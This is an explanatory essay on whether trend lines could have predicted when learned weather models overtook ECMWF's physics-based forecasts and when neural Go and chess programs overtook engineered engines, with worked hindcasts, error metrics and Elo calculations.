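Weather forecasting has a much better record of scores than image or speech recognition. Meteorologists have scored forecasts in much the same way for decades, and anyone with a new method can run it on past dates and compare it with the weather centres' forecasts from the time. But the record for learned methods is short. Before they caught up with physics-based methods in late 2022, only a few had scores on a common test, and only two of those scores were the best by a learned method up to that point.

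### Physics-based and learned forecasts

The incumbent is *numerical weather prediction*, an engineered method. A weather centre first combines observations with a recent short forecast to produce an *analysis*, its best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A computer then steps the equations of fluid flow and heat forward in time on a three-dimensional grid. Scientists write and tune separate approximations for clouds and other processes smaller than the grid cells. The leading example is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its high-resolution forecast has a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres, 137 vertical levels and time steps of 9 minutes.

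The new method is a neural network that learns from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change. A typical network takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and uses that prediction as the next starting point, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. Developers train most of these networks on ERA5, a *reanalysis* in which ECMWF used one fixed version of its system to reconstruct the weather hour by hour back to 1940.

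*SAFE* (2025) calls root-mean-square error the preeminent metric for learned weather models. To calculate it, researchers square the difference between the forecast and the analysis at every grid point, average over the globe and over many forecasts, and take the square root. Grid cells near the poles are smaller, so they get less weight. The main variable reported is usually the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, about half its sea-level value. This is roughly 5.5 kilometres up. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) recommends it as a particularly good tracer of weather systems outside the tropics. Researchers usually multiply the height by the strength of gravity and give the error in m²/s². An error of 154 m²/s² is about 16 metres.

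### A day per decade

By a common rule of thumb, weather forecasts gain about one day of lead time per decade, so a four-day forecast now is about as good as a three-day forecast was ten years ago. Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023), in *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting*, chart two decades of steady improvement in the IFS and attribute it to many small gains in modelling, computing power, observations and the methods for using them. For comparison, they also plot forecasts by the 2016 version of the IFS. Because that version is fixed, year-to-year changes in its accuracy show how predictable the weather was, and any gain the current IFS makes over it is real improvement.

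This pace is easier to compare with the challenger's when converted into a reduction in error. On WeatherBench, a common test released in February 2020, the IFS had an error of 154 at three days and 334 at five days, an increase of about 47 percent per day of lead time. Gaining one day per decade would therefore cut the three-day error by about a third in ten years, or 4 percent a year. The actual pace just before the crossing may have been slower. Stephan Rasp, who led the team that created WeatherBench, maintains a chart called *Progress of AI-weather models over time*, and in his notes on it he describes ECMWF's upper-air skill as roughly constant over about four years. The hindcasts below assume that the incumbent's error stays constant.

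### Learned models from 2018 to 2022

In 2018, Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer of ECMWF wrote the first paper on an attempt to replace the whole medium-range forecast model with a neural network, according to ECMWF's *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*. Weyn, Durran and Caruana (2020), in *Improving data-driven global weather prediction using deep convolutional neural networks*, describe that network's forecasts as modestly skilful, on a coarse grid of about 6 degrees. Their own 2019 network covered only the northern hemisphere, and its forecasts beat the long-term average for the time of year up to about five days ahead. Neither network has an entry on the WeatherBench leaderboard, so neither can go on a chart with the later ones.

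The 2020 network by Weyn and colleagues covered the globe and has a WeatherBench score. Five months later, Rasp and Thuerey's *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations* (2020) set a new record. The copy of the leaderboard in Ecosyste.ms' *WeatherBench* also lists a weaker 2021 model by Mariana Clare and colleagues.

The next advance came in February 2022 from Ryan Keisler, who had no institutional affiliation. In *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, Keisler (2022) reported that his network was generally better than the American Global Forecast System (GFS) and generally worse than ECMWF's IFS, both of which are physics-based. Huawei's Pangu-Weather followed in November 2022 and Google DeepMind's GraphCast in December. ECMWF describes Pangu-Weather as the first model with a claim to outperform the IFS on most variables.

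| Learned model | First public | Three-day error | IFS three-day error | Five-day error as a multiple of the IFS's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weyn and colleagues | March 2020 | 373 | 154 | 1.83 |
| Rasp and Thuerey | August 2020 | 268 | 154 | 1.49 |
| Clare and colleagues | 2021 | 375 | 154 | 1.88 |
| Keisler | February 2022 | – | – | – |
| Pangu-Weather | November 2022 | – | – | 0.97 |
| GraphCast | December 2022 | – | – | 0.90 |

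The last three models have no entry on the original WeatherBench leaderboard. The ratios for Pangu-Weather and GraphCast come from *Weather Forecasting on ERA5 5-day lead time*, a page on Wizwand, a site that collects published results. The page lists errors of 299 for Pangu-Weather, 278 for GraphCast and 309 for the IFS. These figures are second-hand, so the ratios are approximate.

The IFS scores 309 on that list and 334 on WeatherBench, 8 percent apart, because the two tests use different grids and years. Rasp had the same problem when he put models from different tests on one chart. He estimated some of the scores by comparing each model with the IFS score its developers had reported, and he advises readers to imagine an error bar of 10 percent either way. With that much uncertainty, the chart alone could not establish that Pangu-Weather was ahead.

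If the IFS's error grows by 47 percent per day, Rasp and Thuerey's three-day forecast was about as accurate as an IFS forecast for 4.4 days ahead, a gap of about 1.4 days in lead time. Gaining one day of lead time per decade, the IFS would have needed 14 years to make up that gap, whereas learned models did so in 27 months.

### Three hindcasts

At the end of 2020, a forecaster had two record scores for learned models, 373 in March and 268 in August. The record had fallen by 105 ÷ 5 = 21 a month and was still 268 − 154 = 114 above the IFS score. At that rate, learned models would match the IFS 114 ÷ 21 = 5.4 months after August 2020, in January 2021. On a logarithmic scale, the gap is ln(268 ÷ 154) = 0.554 and closes by ln(373 ÷ 268) ÷ 5 = 0.066 a month, which puts the crossing 8.4 months after August, in April 2021. Two scores are too few to calculate a confidence interval for either date.

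Nobody had improved on the record since August, so a more cautious forecast would spread the improvement over all nine months from March to December. That lowers the closing rate to 11.7 a month and moves the predicted crossing to October 2021, or to March 2022 if the extrapolation uses logarithms.

By the end of 2021, the line through the two records had predicted a crossing that hadn't happened, and the record was still 268. Averaging the improvement over the 21 months since March 2020 gives 5 a month and a crossing in November 2023, or a year later with logarithms. If the forecaster includes Clare and colleagues' weaker model, the lines never meet. Its error of 375 is slightly worse than the first score in the series, so a line fitted to all three scores is flat or rising, whichever month of 2021 the forecaster assigns to that score.

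In mid-2022, the forecaster also had Keisler's results, but they were not on the WeatherBench leaderboard. Keisler compared his network with the earlier learned models over the whole globe but showed the errors only as curves on a chart. His comparison with the physics-based systems covered only the regions outside the tropics, and for it he shifted his own curve by six hours to correct for an advantage in the starting data. Anyone adding his network to the series therefore had to estimate its score. If the estimate was 20 percent above the IFS's 154, with a margin of 10 percent either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 8 to 32 percent above. The last three rows of the table show the dates given by a least-squares line through the three records, using assumed scores across most of that range.

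| Date of hindcast | Scores used | Straight line | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | Two records | January 2021 | April 2021 |
| End of 2020 | Average improvement since March 2020 | October 2021 | March 2022 |
| End of 2021 | Average improvement since March 2020 | November 2023 | November 2024 |
| End of 2021 | All three models | Never | Never |
| Mid-2022 | Records, with Keisler at 10% above the IFS | March 2022 | April 2022 |
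| Mid-2022 | Records, with Keisler at 20% above | May 2022 | August 2022 |
| Mid-2022 | Records, with Keisler at 30% above | August 2022 | December 2022 |

If the crossing is dated to Pangu-Weather's appearance in November 2022, the first hindcast was 22 months too early, or 19 with logarithms. The average-improvement hindcasts from the end of 2020 were 8 to 13 months too early, and those from the end of 2021 were 12 to 24 months too late. The hindcasts from mid-2022 were all within eight months, although three of their six predicted dates had already passed. By then, Keisler's paper had shown that learned models were close behind ECMWF, so the trend line added little to what the latest result already showed.

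The incumbent's slope hardly affects any of this, because its improvement of 4 percent a year is about 0.5 a month, compared with 5 to 21 a month for the challenger. Almost all the uncertainty came from the challenger's line.

That line was too steep in 2020 because the five months between the two papers were a poor measure of the pace of research. The papers came from separate teams with quite different networks. The network by Weyn and colleagues made its forecasts in repeated six-hour steps, while Rasp and Thuerey trained a separate network to predict day three directly, which is easier. They also trained it first on 150 years of simulated weather from a climate model, which reduced its error from 314 to 268. Without this pretraining, the straight line through the two records would have reached the IFS in October 2021 instead of January.

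The later advances also required far more computing. Rasp and Thuerey trained each network in about a day on one consumer graphics processor. Keisler needed five and a half days on a more powerful one, at a cost of about $370. Rasp and colleagues report that Pangu-Weather trained for 16 days on 192 processors, or about 3,000 processor-days. A forecaster could not have predicted from dates alone when a large company would decide to use that much computing.

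### What specialists expected

Rasp and Thuerey had better information than a trend line, and they expected the opposite result. In a paper published online in August 2020 and in a journal in 2021, they wrote that a purely data-driven approach was unlikely to close the large gap to the best physics-based models because not enough training data existed.

They based this view on their experiments. Larger networks made better forecasts, but the improvement was levelling off and the networks were increasingly *overfitting*, learning details of the training data that don't carry over to new weather. Finer grids also helped, but a finer grid probably needs a larger network and therefore more data. They had supplemented the real record with climate simulations, but these had a resolution of only about 100 kilometres. They thought the available data would not be enough to train a network that could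 compete with a model running at 10 kilometres.

Pangu-Weather and GraphCast used little more real-world data than had been available in 2020. Both were trained on ERA5 data from 1979 onwards, at a resolution of about 28 kilometres. They didn't need to match the IFS's resolution because the standard test averages every forecast onto a much coarser 1.5-degree grid before scoring it. ECMWF also notes that learned models forecast accurately with about 13 vertical levels and no explicit clouds. The argument about training data may have been sound for a network that imitates the IFS in full detail, but a network could beat the IFS on the main metric with much less data.

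Other specialists were cautious too. ECMWF published a ten-year plan for machine learning in 2021, but it recalls that weather centres then treated replacing the whole physics model more as a testbed and "scientific playground" than as a serious alternative. Most work used networks to speed up or correct parts of the existing system. Weyn and colleagues thought the main promise of their network was its speed, which would let forecasters run a large number of forecasts at once with little computing power.

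The hindcasts at the end of 2020 were therefore right that a crossing was coming, and the specialists' stated reasons for doubt proved wrong within about two years. This favours trend lines only slightly, because a forecaster who used the same two scores in the same way would have predicted the crossing for early 2021, and by the end of that year the specialists would have looked right.

### A fairer comparison in 2023

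The first claims that learned models had overtaken conventional ones came from tests that started the learned models from ERA5, which gave them an advantage. For a forecast starting at midnight, ERA5 includes observations from up to nine hours later, while ECMWF's live forecast can use only the next three hours. Rasp and colleagues report that GraphCast's error differed by up to 5 percent between start times with the longer and shorter look-ahead. That is more than Pangu-Weather's lead over the IFS in five-day forecasts, which was about 3 percent.

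Ben Bouallègue and colleagues, who work at ECMWF, removed this advantage by starting Pangu-Weather from the same operational analysis as the IFS. In the northern hemisphere in the winter of 2022–23, its error beyond three days was about the same as the IFS's. At two days, the result depended on the season. In summer especially, Pangu-Weather was better for temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 kilometres up) but worse for the height of the 500 hPa surface, where its errors grew quickly over the central Arctic. In winter, its temperature errors at 850 hPa were noticeably larger than the IFS's. Pangu-Weather also did well when checked against thermometer readings at European weather stations. This matters because forecasts are usually checked against an analysis that ECMWF's own model helped to produce.

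Compared on equal terms, Pangu-Weather matched the IFS on the headline metric but did not clearly beat it. The crossing is better dated to a period beginning in November 2022 than to that month alone. ECMWF began running several learned models live in early 2023 and broadly confirmed their claimed improvements.

### Why squared error favours smooth forecasts

Suppose a storm will bring a wind of 20 metres per second to one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other calm. A forecaster who picks one town is right half the time and wrong by 20 in both towns the other half, for an average squared error of 200. A forecaster who predicts 10 for both towns is always wrong by 10, for a squared error of 100. The second forecast scores better even though neither town will have a wind of 10.

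A network trained to minimize squared error tends to make smooth forecasts. Rasp and Thuerey saw this clearly in their five-day rainfall forecasts, which contained no extreme events. Rasp charted three-day errors because smoothing matters less at that range than at longer ones.

To check whether smoothing explained Pangu-Weather's results, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues compared how much each system's forecasts varied around the normal weather for the time of year. Pangu-Weather's forecasts varied about as much as the IFS's and did not become noticeably smoother at longer lead times. They lacked small-scale detail, but small scales contribute little to the 500 hPa score. Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, gives similar figures for the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), ECMWF's own learned model. The typical difference between its six-day forecasts for different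 dates was 120 metres, compared with 121 for the IFS and 124 for the real atmosphere. Smoothing therefore accounts for little of the learned models' success on the large-scale pattern, but it matters a great deal for local extremes.

### Cyclones and extreme weather

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues tested Pangu-Weather and the IFS on the tropical cyclones of 2018. Beyond two days, Pangu-Weather's position errors were slightly smaller, but the difference was not statistically significant. It clearly underestimated the storms' intensity, predicting central pressures that were too high and winds that were too weak. It also missed more of the weaker storms. Of 107 cyclones, 86 appeared in the IFS's five-day forecasts and 61 in Pangu-Weather's. For storms of hurricane strength, the counts were almost equal, at 34 and 33.

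Part of the difference comes from Pangu-Weather's coarser grid. The 2016 version of the IFS, running at a similar resolution, was worse on intensity than the operational IFS but better than Pangu-Weather.

Learned models still have this weakness, though they have improved in other ways. In two-day forecasts of Storm Éowyn, which hit Ireland and Britain in January 2025, AIFS located the strongest winds more accurately than the IFS did, but its maximum wind was 33 metres per second, compared with 46 in the IFS. Magnusson concludes that AIFS can capture extremes but misses the magnitude of some types. For Storm Boris in September 2024, AIFS predicted very extreme rainfall totals in central Europe but missed the local structure.

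A learned model can do better than the physics-based method on some extremes. For hot summer days in Europe, Pangu-Weather was better than the IFS at distinguishing days above a given threshold from days below it, after correction for its overall bias. The difference was statistically significant for moderately rare heat, between the 75th and 90th percentiles. This is weak evidence about record-breaking weather, which by definition lies outside what a network has seen for that place. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues name unseen extremes as a particular concern about learned forecasts, and ECMWF asks how a learned model would handle the effect of a volcanic eruption.

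### Forecasts that give probabilities

ECMWF also runs an *ensemble*, a set of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions, to estimate how likely each outcome is. Averaging the 50 gives a very smooth forecast with a low squared error. Rasp and colleagues found that the best single-forecast learned models beat this average only for the first three to six days, after which the average had the lowest error. If the ensemble average counts as the established method, these models had not overtaken it at longer lead times in 2023.

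A better comparison uses the *continuous ranked probability score*, which is lower for better forecasts. It is the average distance between the ensemble's members and the actual result, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. In the two-town example, an ensemble with half its members at 20 and half at 0 scores 10 − 5 = 5 for each town, whichever one the storm hits. For a single forecast, the score is the absolute error, so predicting 10 for both towns scores 10, and picking one town also scores 10 on average. Smoothing no longer improves the score, and the ensemble that represents both possibilities scores best.

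ECMWF trained an ensemble version of AIFS directly on this score, which removes the incentive to smooth the forecasts. ECMWF now describes learned models as superior in both single-forecast and ensemble scores. In 2025, however, Magnusson showed examples of the learned ensemble still producing spurious snowfall and unrealistic patterns over high ground late in the forecast.

### From experiment to daily use

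ECMWF made the single-forecast version of AIFS operational in February 2025, 27 months after Pangu-Weather appeared, and the ensemble version in July 2025. ECMWF reports that the single-forecast version outperforms the IFS on the vast majority of scores and predicts cyclone tracks notably better, but still underestimates cyclone intensity. *SAFE* reports that Google's Weather app uses learned models and that the American weather agency NOAA has several experimental ones.

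Learned models overtook the IFS far more decisively in computing efficiency than in accuracy. A learned model can produce a ten-day forecast in a couple of minutes on one graphics processor, while the IFS takes about 30 minutes on around 50 computer nodes. ECMWF estimates that using a learned model cuts the energy for the forecasting step by a factor of roughly 1,000. A weather centre would have had good reason to adopt a learned model even if it were only as accurate as the IFS.

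ECMWF still runs the IFS, its physics-based model. It expects learned models to become the default for most uses but thinks physics-based models are unlikely to disappear in the foreseeable future, because they offer a much wider range of products and can serve as a backup in unprecedented conditions.

### A challenger that starts from the incumbent's analysis

Learned models also depend on the physics-based system. They train on ERA5, which ECMWF produced with the IFS, and AIFS starts each forecast from an analysis that the IFS helps to create. The energy comparison above excludes the energy used to make that analysis. Rasp and Thuerey pointed out in 2020 that a learned model that matched physics-based models would still need them for its starting conditions.

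The two trend lines are therefore not independent. If ECMWF improves its analysis, both systems start from a better estimate and make better forecasts. For roughly the first four days, Pangu-Weather was generally more accurate when it started from the newer operational analysis than from ERA5, although it was trained on ERA5. Rasp and colleagues cite estimates that useful forecasts could eventually extend from about 10 days ahead to 15, with half of that gain coming from better starting conditions. Better starting conditions would lower both lines without changing the gap between them much.

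The two systems' errors also tend to rise and fall together. For six-day forecasts over Europe in the winter of 2022–23, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between the daily errors of Pangu-Weather and the IFS. Both systems had the same severe failure on 6 February. If the two sets of errors vary equally, this correlation makes the day-to-day scatter in their difference about a third smaller than it would be for independent errors. A comparison on the same dates can therefore detect a lead smaller than Rasp's 10 percent margin.

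A learned system that worked directly from observations would be more independent of the established method. GraphDOP, an ECMWF prototype, learns to predict future observations from current ones without using a physics-based analysis. Its forecasts are improving but still less accurate than those of the IFS.

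## Go and chess engines: successive challengers, and an incumbent that adopted the new technique

Meteorologists can check a forecast against the weather. A program that plays Go or chess has no such yardstick, so people judge it by its results against other players. The usual metric is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points above another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

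expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 230 points means 79 percent. Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so the scale is already logarithmic and a forecaster should fit a straight line to the ratings without taking their logarithms. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, charted the ratings of chess programs and found steady linear improvement over several decades, while the speed of computers grew exponentially. Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in quality. The crossing date is the same on either view, because two programs with equal ratings are also equal in quality.

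### Why ratings need shared opponents

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to every player in a pool would leave all the predictions unchanged, so ratings from different pools can't be compared directly. For example, *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) lists the free program GNU Go at 1,800 on CGOS, a server where Go programs play each other. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) lists it at 431 in the tournament Google DeepMind ran for its program AlphaGo, on a scale anchored to a human professional's rating. A chart that joined the two pools would show a false drop of almost 1,400 points.

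The shared opponents also have to be reasonably close in strength. AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other programs, which on its own implies a lead of about 1,080 points. One more loss would have cut that to about 960. Silver and colleagues therefore linked the top of the scale to the bottom through closer contests, by including weakened versions of AlphaGo in the tournament and games in which the other programs started with four extra stones.

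Go players also have ranks, which run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards for strong amateurs. Professionals have a separate series. On KGS, a server where people and programs both play, one dan rank equals roughly 230 Elo points. One rank also corresponds to about one stone of handicap.

### Hand-written knowledge, random playouts and networks

Go is hard for computers because a typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and counting stones reveals little about who is winning. Early programmers wrote rules for recognizing good shapes and local threats, and GNU Go is a late example of this approach. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* estimates strength from handicap games against people. At the end of 1997, programs won two of three games against trainee professionals who gave them an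 11-stone handicap, which suggests a level of about 6 kyu.

*Monte Carlo tree search* dates from 2006. To judge a move, the program plays many games to the end from the resulting position, choosing moves at random or by a quick rule, and counts its wins. It then concentrates on the moves that have done best so far, so it needs no hand-written rule for judging who is ahead. The best programs also used patterns taken from expert games to decide which moves to examine, so they were partly learned, but programmers designed the patterns and most of the rest.

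These programs climbed quickly on KGS. The forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011) dates the first steady 3-dan rating, by a program called Zen, to August 2010. Zen had reached 5 dan by June 2011 and 6 dan by March 2012, according to *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012). A participant in the 2012 thread recalled that many people had expected programs to stall once they reached the dan ranks, but said this hadn't happened. Progress stalled almost immediately afterward, and the leading search programs were still at 6 dan in November 2015.

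The third approach borrowed the convolutional networks that had won at image recognition. Researchers treated the board as a 19-by-19 image and trained a network to predict an expert's next move. The network could then play its top prediction without looking ahead. Two groups published this idea independently in the same month: Clark and Storkey (2014) in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, and Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. In November 2015, Tian and Zhu published *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, which described a Facebook network trained to predict the next three moves instead of one.

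| Opponent | Clark and Storkey, wins (%) | Maddison and colleagues, wins (%) | Tian and Zhu, wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | 85–91 | 97 | 99.7 |
| Pachi, 10,000 playouts a move | – | 47 | 94 |
| Pachi, 100,000 playouts a move | – | 11 | 74 |
| Fuego, 100,000 playouts a move | – | 12.5 | 91 |

Pachi and Fuego are free programs that use Monte Carlo search. Clark and Storkey, who estimated their networks' level at 4 to 5 kyu, also found that the networks won 12 to 14 percent of games against an older version of Fuego that had ten seconds per move. Tian and Zhu put two of their networks on the KGS Go server, where the networks played at about 1 to 2 dan against people. Tian and Zhu described their networks as still far behind the best commercial search programs.

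Games won are a much better metric here than prediction accuracy. Between Maddison and colleagues' network and Tian and Zhu's, accuracy rose only from 55 to 57 percent, while wins against the stronger Pachi rose from 11 to 74 percent. A forecaster charting accuracy would have thought the networks had nearly stopped improving.

### Two forecasts from late 2015

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2015 wanted to know when a Go program would reach professional level. In March 2012, Zen had beaten Takemiya Masaki, a top-ranked professional, with a four-stone handicap in its favor. Zen was then ranked 6 dan on KGS, and four stones are worth about four ranks, so a fair guess for professional level is 10 dan, one rank above the top of the KGS scale.

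The pooled version of the forecast uses the best rank of any program at the end of each year, regardless of how the program works. From 2010 to 2015 these ranks are 3, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6 dan. A least-squares line through them rises by 0.51 ranks a year and is at 6.6 dan at the end of 2015, so it reaches 10 dan about 6.6 years later, in the summer of 2022. A line through only the last four years is flat and never reaches 10 dan.

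For the separate version, the forecaster plots only programs based on deep networks. These improved from between 4 and 5 kyu in December 2014 to between 1 and 2 dan in November 2015. They gained five ranks in 11 months, or about 5.5 a year. At this pace they would match the search programs in September 2016 and the professionals in June 2017.

The best network of December 2014 was Maddison and colleagues', not Clark and Storkey's, so a stricter best-to-date line starts there, with Pachi as the shared opponent. Maddison and colleagues' network won 11 percent of its games against Pachi, which puts it 363 points below Pachi. The later network won 73.7 percent, which puts it 179 points above, for a gain of 542 points, or 2.4 ranks. Since Pachi was at about 2 dan, this line starts higher and rises less steeply than one starting from Clark and Storkey's network. Using Fuego as the shared opponent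 would give a gain of 740 points for the same two networks, so the slope also depends on the choice of opponent.

| Programs plotted | Level with search programs | Level with professionals |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2010–2015 | – | Summer 2022 |
| All, 2012–2015 | – | Never |
| Deep networks, by estimated rank | September 2016 | June 2017 |
| Deep networks, by results against Pachi | February 2017 | September 2018 |
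| What happened, by date of publication | January 2016 | January 2016 |

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, five games to none in October 2015. Google DeepMind kept the result private until January 2016, so a strict hindcast from late 2015 can't use it. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

All the forecasts were too late, the pooled one by more than six years and the separate ones by about one and a half to two and a half years. The pooled line failed because it averaged a fast rise and a long plateau in a method that was about to be overtaken. Each separate line rested on two points only 11 months apart, so its slope might have reflected a brief burst of progress.

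The separate version also depends on which networks count. Maddison and colleagues mention NeuroGo, a much smaller network from 1996 that reached about 13 kyu when combined with a conventional search. Adding it to the two estimated ranks gives a line that reaches professional level in the early 2030s, later than the pooled line. A forecaster could justify leaving NeuroGo out because it lacked the depth and hardware of the networks on graphics processors that had recently transformed image and speech recognition, but that reason depends on how the methods work, which the trend lines don't show.

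In late 2015, a forecaster could have chosen to plot deep networks without much hindsight. Search programs had stalled for over three years, and teams at Google and Facebook had both taken up deep networks. The forecaster could also have foreseen part of the jump. Maddison and colleagues had found that their network with search beat the same network without it in 87 percent of games, a gain of about 325 points. Tian and Zhu got 90 percent with far fewer playouts. The trend lines for networks without search left out this gain, although anyone willing to combine the two methods could have had it.

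### AlphaGo's rating and its hardware

AlphaGo made that combination. It used one network to suggest moves and another, the *value network*, to estimate who would win from a given position. Both worked inside a Monte Carlo tree search, which averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout. DeepMind trained the first network on about 30 million positions from human games, then improved a copy of it by self-play. It trained the value network on another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

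| Program | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | – | 1,929 |
| Zen | 8 | – | 1,888 |
| Pachi | 16 | – | 1,298 |
| Fuego | 16 | – | 1,148 |
| GNU Go | 1 | – | 431 |

Fan Hui's rating on this scale was 2,908, about 980 points, or 4.3 ranks, above Crazy Stone, so the guess of 10 dan for professional level is about right for him. It is too low for Lee Sedol, whose rating of around 3,500 converts to nearly 13 dan. The pooled line reaches Lee's level around the start of 2028, and the line through the networks' estimated ranks reaches it at the end of 2017.

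### Brundage on whether AlphaGo was off trend

The day before the Lee Sedol match, the policy researcher Miles Brundage asked in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* whether AlphaGo's success was as sudden as people thought. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected a victory like AlphaGo's to take about another decade. But Michael Bowling, a specialist in game-playing programs, had told Brundage a year earlier that it would take five years at most. Brundage also reports that Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was one year too early.

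Yamashita's forecast was considerably better than the pooled forecast from 2015, although it had four fewer years of data. Some of that must be luck, because he extended the search programs' trend line while it was steep, and after it flattened, another method made up the shortfall at about the right time. The CGOS server, an obvious source of data for checking the forecast along the way, did not run from 2012 to 2015.

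Brundage mainly argues that AlphaGo should not be put on the same trend line as earlier programs without allowing for its resources. He prefers to track several records at once, such as the best performance by a small team with modest hardware and the best by a large team with much more. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's program had one or two. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, more than any earlier Go program. He also mentions its large set of human games as a possible advantage. After these allowances, he writes, it isn't obvious that AlphaGo departed from the trend, though judging by the published results it may have been a few years early.

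Brundage's evidence on hardware comes from DeepMind's tests. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,181, which he calls only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. Its lead over Crazy Stone was about 250 points, or one rank.

Two results from the same tests weaken this argument. Adding one more graphics processor raised AlphaGo's rating to 2,738, some 800 points above Crazy Stone, so it did not need an enormous cluster to be far ahead. When DeepMind removed both networks but kept the 48 ordinary processors, the rating fell to 1,457, well below Crazy Stone. Hardware helped AlphaGo a great deal, but mainly because AlphaGo used it to run the networks.

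Brundage also used the relation between hardware and Elo to project AlphaGo's rating at the longer thinking time of the Lee Sedol match. Going from two seconds a move to about five minutes is roughly seven doublings of computation. AlphaGo would need to gain about 50 points per doubling to rise from 3,140 to 3,500, and his projection suggested this might be achievable. The last step in DeepMind's tests, from 176 to 280 graphics processors, had added 28 points, or about 42 per doubling. *performance trends in ai* (2017) infers from another of Brundage's graphs of these results that exponential growth in hardware brings only linear growth in Elo, or less.

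He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning, and it won. But DeepMind had also spent the months since October improving the program, so the match was an imperfect test of his projection. As with Pangu-Weather, adjusting for resources is more useful for explaining a jump afterward than for predicting it.

### AlphaZero and Leela against Stockfish

In chess, the incumbent was Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers maintain. Its *alpha-beta search* examined tens of millions of positions a second and skipped lines of play that could not affect the choice of move. At the end of each line, a hand-written evaluation function added up points for features such as pieces, pawn structure and king safety. The volunteers tuned this function by running huge numbers of test games, but Stockfish was still an engineered method because people had decided what the function should measure.

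Google DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017. It started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It chose moves with a tree search that used a neural network and no longer used playouts. In 100 games against Stockfish it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, for a score of 64 percent, equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo points.

Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the first match. Stockfish was a year-old version with little memory, and both sides had a fixed minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its ability to manage its time. DeepMind later published a match of 1,000 games with a normal clock, in which AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero's lead was about 52 rating points, half its lead in the first match. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody else could enter it in a shared rating pool. Its first public result already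 put it ahead of Stockfish, so forecasters had no earlier results from which to extend a trend.

Leela Chess Zero provided a public record of the new method's results. Volunteers started the project in early 2018 to reproduce AlphaZero openly, using donated GPU time. Leela soon played Stockfish in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where each season's top two engines play a 100-game final.

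| TCEC final | Winner | Loser | Score | Lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | Stockfish | Leela | 50.5–49.5 | 3 |
| Spring 2019 | Leela | Stockfish | 53.5–46.5 | 24 |
| Autumn 2019 | Stockfish | AllieStein | 54.5–45.5 | 31 |
| Spring 2020 | Leela | Stockfish | 52.5–47.5 | 17 |
| Summer 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 53.5–46.5 | 24 |
| Autumn 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 54.5–45.5 | 31 |

AllieStein was another neural-network engine. The title changed hands four times in about 18 months. The two kinds of discharge lamp had also traded places, but much more slowly.

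Some of these crossings may not have been real. In the spring 2019 final, Leela won 14 games, lost 7 and drew 79. If the two engines had been equally strong, chance would typically have moved the score by about 2.3 points either way, so Leela's finish 3.5 points above an even score is weak evidence that it was stronger. A hundred games with many draws cannot reliably separate engines 20 rating points apart. Stockfish also ran on ordinary processors and Leela on graphics processors, and there is no obviously fair way to match the two. A faster graphics card in Leela's machine could have changed the crossing date without any change to either program.

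### Stockfish adopts a neural network

Stockfish won the summer 2020 final with its hand-written evaluation. In August 2020, its developers added a neural one called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu had invented the design in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess.

NNUE is small enough to run on an ordinary processor inside a very fast search. About 41,000 yes-or-no inputs for each side describe where the other pieces stand in relation to that side's king. Most moves change only a few of these inputs, so the program can adjust the sums in the network's first and largest layer instead of recalculating them. The remaining layers are tiny. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search but replaced its hand-written evaluation with the network's in most positions.

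In the developers' tests at fast speeds, the new version was about 90 Elo points stronger than the old one, several times the margin in any of the finals between Stockfish and Leela.

A forecaster who extended Stockfish's earlier line would have missed this. Suppose an incumbent leads by 30 points and gains 40 a year, while the challenger gains 60. The gap closes by 20 points a year, so the lines should meet in a year and a half. After half a year, when the gap is 20 points, the incumbent adopts the challenger's technique and gains 90 points at once. The gap grows to 110 points, which would take another five and a half years to close at the old rates.

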